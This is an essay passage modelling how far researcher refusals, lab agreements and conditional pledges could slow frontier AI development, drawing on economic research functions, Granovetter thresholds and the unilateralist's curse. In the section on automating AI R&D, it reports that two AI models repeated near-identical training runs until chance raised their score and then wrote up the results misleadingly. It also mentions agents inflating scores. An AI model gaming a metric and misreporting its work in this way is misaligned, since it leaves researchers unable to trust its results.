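The figure of 0.5 is a guess, and the published evidence does not pin it down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic equation for research:

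rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and A is the current efficiency of AI algorithms. The exponent λ, which is 0.5 in the example above, measures how much additional researchers speed up the work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays constant, β affects how long the programme takes, but the percentage that a refusal adds to that time depends on λ and not on β.

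Most studies estimate the ratio of λ to β rather than λ itself. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses a ratio of 1.25 for software and assumes that λ is 0.4, so β is 0.32. But λ = 1 and β = 0.8 would give the same ratio. A 30 per cent refusal would stretch ten years to 11.5 if λ is 0.4 and to 14.3 if λ is 1. *GATE* also applies its exponent to research spending rather than to the number of people, and one of its calculations uses 0.14 instead of 0.4.

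Company budgets are another clue to how much research depends on people. If an extra dollar spent on staff bought more research than an extra dollar spent on chips, a sensible company would already have moved money from chips to staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company has found the best mix, each input's share of the cost equals its exponent in the formula for research effort. They cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If progress is proportional to research effort, the exponent on people is about a third, and a 30 per cent refusal delays progress by 1.3 years.

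That share has probably fallen. Staff account for only about 15 per cent of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and computing, although both categories cover much besides research. Cost shares are also useful only for estimating the effects of small changes. A company that lost 30 per cent of its researchers in a week might suffer far more than cost shares would suggest.

The model also holds the workforce constant, which is unrealistic for this industry. According to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the total staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a company that lost 30 per cent of its staff would be back to its old size in four to six months. Its recruits would need training, and it would still be smaller than if nobody had left. Even so, a refusal that causes a two-year delay in the model might delay a fast-growing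 company by less than a year.

### When machines do part of the work

If AI does 70 per cent of the research tasks, and more machine work can partly make up for missing people, the exponent on human labour falls from 0.5 to 0.15 (30 per cent of 0.5). A 30 per cent refusal without replacements then causes a delay of about half a year instead of two years.

The table shows how many years a programme would take with a refusal if it would take ten without one. In the last column, the employer replaces 80 per cent of the refusers with people who are 90 per cent as productive.

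| Assumption | Exponent on human labour | 30% refuse, no replacements | 30% refuse, most replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indispensable in proportion | 1 | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| Square root, no automation | 0.5 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| AI does 26% of tasks | 0.37 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| AI does 70% of tasks | 0.15 | 10.5 | 10.1 |

The 26 per cent comes from a report by Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If that is a fair measure of the share of tasks automated, the delay that refusers could cause shrank by about a quarter in those five months. It may not be, because AI does many tasks only partly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier company into over sixty tasks and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5, rather than counting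 the automated ones.

The opposite view is that the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks. A thousand AI agents running experiments are of little use if nobody can tell which results are reliable. Suppose that machines finish their 70 per cent of the work almost instantly, leaving only the three years of work that people must do. If 30 per cent of those people refuse and nobody can replace them, the programme takes 4.3 years. That is 43 per cent longer, the same proportion as if everyone were indispensable, but the delay is only 1.3 years because the machines had already shortened the programme. The employer could reduce the delay further by retraining people whose old tasks AI has taken over.

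Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports the bottleneck view for now. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and said that people remained involved as AI automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Very few changes therefore went through without people, although their share of the work may have been smaller than 88 per cent, since steering a change may take an engineer only a minute.

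Google has since sounded more excited about this acceleration. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google has a reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview, but newer models may also have increased the acceleration since the report.

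*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers at Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for how slowly Sol's method ran, they found that it achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew the human paper still could not match its technique, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

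This was one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion. In two case studies, agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Such failures give some refusers more power than the table suggests. A company could probably manage without many of its programmers, but it would suffer from losing the people who choose which ideas to pursue and notice when an agent has inflated its score. Chan and colleagues expect AI progress to slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers. An exponent of 0.15 would leave progress at about 70 per cent of its old speed after such a cut, so they evidently think human researchers matter more than that exponent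 implies.

This power may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so researchers may not know when they have become replaceable. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier company's computers could do the work of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. A refusal by human researchers would then cause little delay, so those who want to use their bargaining power should not wait for full automation to convince them of the danger.

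### Computing power

A company that loses researchers can spend their salaries on running more AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, think the company was probably still spending little on AI coding compared with salaries and experiments.

Experiments take far more computing than the final training of a model. By one estimate, they used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If researchers are already waiting for chips, a company loses little when some of them leave, because the rest can use the same chips to run the most promising experiments. But AI agents need those chips too, so a shortage also limits how far they can replace people.

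Economists have tried to measure how well researchers and experimental computing can substitute for each other, but the results are unclear. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, or with both. The answers would also help researchers judge what a refusal could achieve.

If chips are the main limit, local residents may be better placed than researchers to delay AI. Companies would keep their chips even if most of their AI researchers resigned, but a town that refuses a data centre limits the work that both people and machines can do, unless the company builds it elsewhere. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

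### How long everyone can hold out

A refusal by laboratories could in principle cause a much longer delay than one by individuals, because a laboratory that stops also withdraws its chips and software agents. But the delay lasts only while the laboratories keep refusing. Suppose ten of them agree to stop some kind of work, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of defecting in any year. The chance that all ten keep the agreement for one year is 0.95^10, or 60 per cent. For ten years, it is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. Even if each laboratory had only a 1 per cent chance of defecting per year, the chance that all ten would keep the agreement for the decade would be just 37 per cent.

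A collective refusal can sometimes survive one defection. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's paper defeated the plan to keep fission results secret because everyone could read it. But a laboratory that resumes training alone has only its own staff and chips, so the other laboratories have some time to respond, though they may respond by resuming too.

The assumption of independence fails if the same event tempts every laboratory. A war, or a government demanding military AI, might lead all ten to defect in the same month. For a given risk per laboratory, this makes it more likely that none defects, because defections fall in the same years instead of being spread out. In the extreme case where the ten always act together, there is a 60 per cent chance that all of them hold for ten years, but if the agreement fails, all ten defect at once.

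Defections are also not independent if one encourages others, as probably happened after 2022, when growing numbers of Japanese universities applied for defence grants. This encouragement speeds up later defections but not the first. The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay at 5 per cent. It might fall as laboratories learn to trust and inspect one another, or rise as the forbidden system becomes cheaper to build and more valuable.

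### Why a refusal may never start

Defections can lead to more defections, and refusals can spread the same way. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose each of ten researchers will refuse only once a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 refuses whatever the others do. That is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1, their joint refusal is enough for the next, and so on until all ten have refused. If the researcher whose threshold is 1 is replaced by a slightly more cautious one whose threshold is 2, the first person still refuses, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting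 for at least two refusals. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of refusers has fallen from ten to one.

Inferring researchers' opinions from their behaviour is therefore risky. The people who continued Joseph Redmon's program after he quit may simply have had higher thresholds for quitting. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a large walkout may include many people who joined reluctantly.

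Macy and Evtushenko (2020) confirm that small changes in a group can make a cascade fail even when its members strongly want the outcome. They also find that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result more predictable. In the stalled group of ten, one person with a threshold of 2 might refuse early after a bad day at work, which would restart the cascade. Organisers can't count on this, but it suggests that one failed attempt is weak evidence that the next will fail.

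Real researchers also know less than the people in the example. An employee may not hear about a refusal in another team, let alone at another company, and she may care much more about what her closest colleagues do than about how many people refuse in total.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge, which binds nobody until enough people have signed, could restart a stalled refusal. In the group of ten, only one researcher would refuse without a pledge, but every researcher would refuse if the other nine did. All ten would therefore sign a pledge that takes effect at ten signatures.

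To make this work, the organisers have to decide who counts as a frontier researcher. No one can tell whether seventy per cent have signed without a list, and a company could dilute the percentage by changing job titles. A trusted third party should probably keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, or early signatories will run much the same risk as people who refuse alone. Everyone also has to know exactly what they will stop doing on the day the pledge takes effect.

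Choosing the trigger is harder. If it is 100 per cent, nobody can leave the sacrifice to others, because the pledge fails unless everyone signs, but a single person who thinks the work is safe can block it. If it is 30 per cent, the pledge is much more likely to take effect, but it may delay development by only the months or couple of years shown in the table, and everyone has a reason to hope that others will make up the 30 per cent. Different triggers might suit different groups. A few dozen people who can manage the largest training runs could aim for near-unanimity among themselves, which would be hopeless across a company of thousands.

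A pledge also can't make people willing to refuse if they aren't already. Only about 4 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google initially signed the July 2026 letter, which didn't ask them to give up anything. Some who didn't sign might still join a pledge that assured them others would join too, but a great many would have to do so for the total to reach even 30 per cent.

Companies could also promise to stop if their competitors do, as the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi asked of DeepMind. Such a promise commits a company to little until the others match it, so a company that refuses either wants to continue regardless or doubts that it could verify the others' compliance. That doubt is reasonable, and outside inspection would help resolve it.

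### The unilateralist's curse

A refusal can fail even if nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take an action that affects the rest. If each relies on her own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best.

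Suppose that a new kind of AI system is too dangerous to build, and that ten laboratories study the question honestly. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. The most optimistic laboratory effectively makes the decision. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is likely to be a bidder who has overestimated the item's value.

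Better pay for refusers or penalties for greed would not solve this problem, because the laboratory that goes ahead believes it is doing good. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. An AI company could follow it by training a doubtful system only if most of its competitors' safety teams also thought the system safe. With the error rates above, the chance that six or more of ten teams would wrongly approve the system is about one in 7,000. The real chance would be much higher, because AI companies hire similar people and use similar tests, so their mistakes are not independent.

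Conformity has drawbacks too, since many useful discoveries began with someone who ignored the consensus. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. These are good objections to conformity as a general rule for scientists, but weaker ones when a mistake would be irreversible. Because the historical record includes only unilateral actions that humanity survived, it is weak evidence about one that might kill everyone.

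The principle also does not require a lone objector to go back to work because most of her colleagues disagree with her. Her resignation withholds only her own labour and leaves the others free to continue. The curse arises because one laboratory can endanger everyone by going ahead, even if the others abstain.
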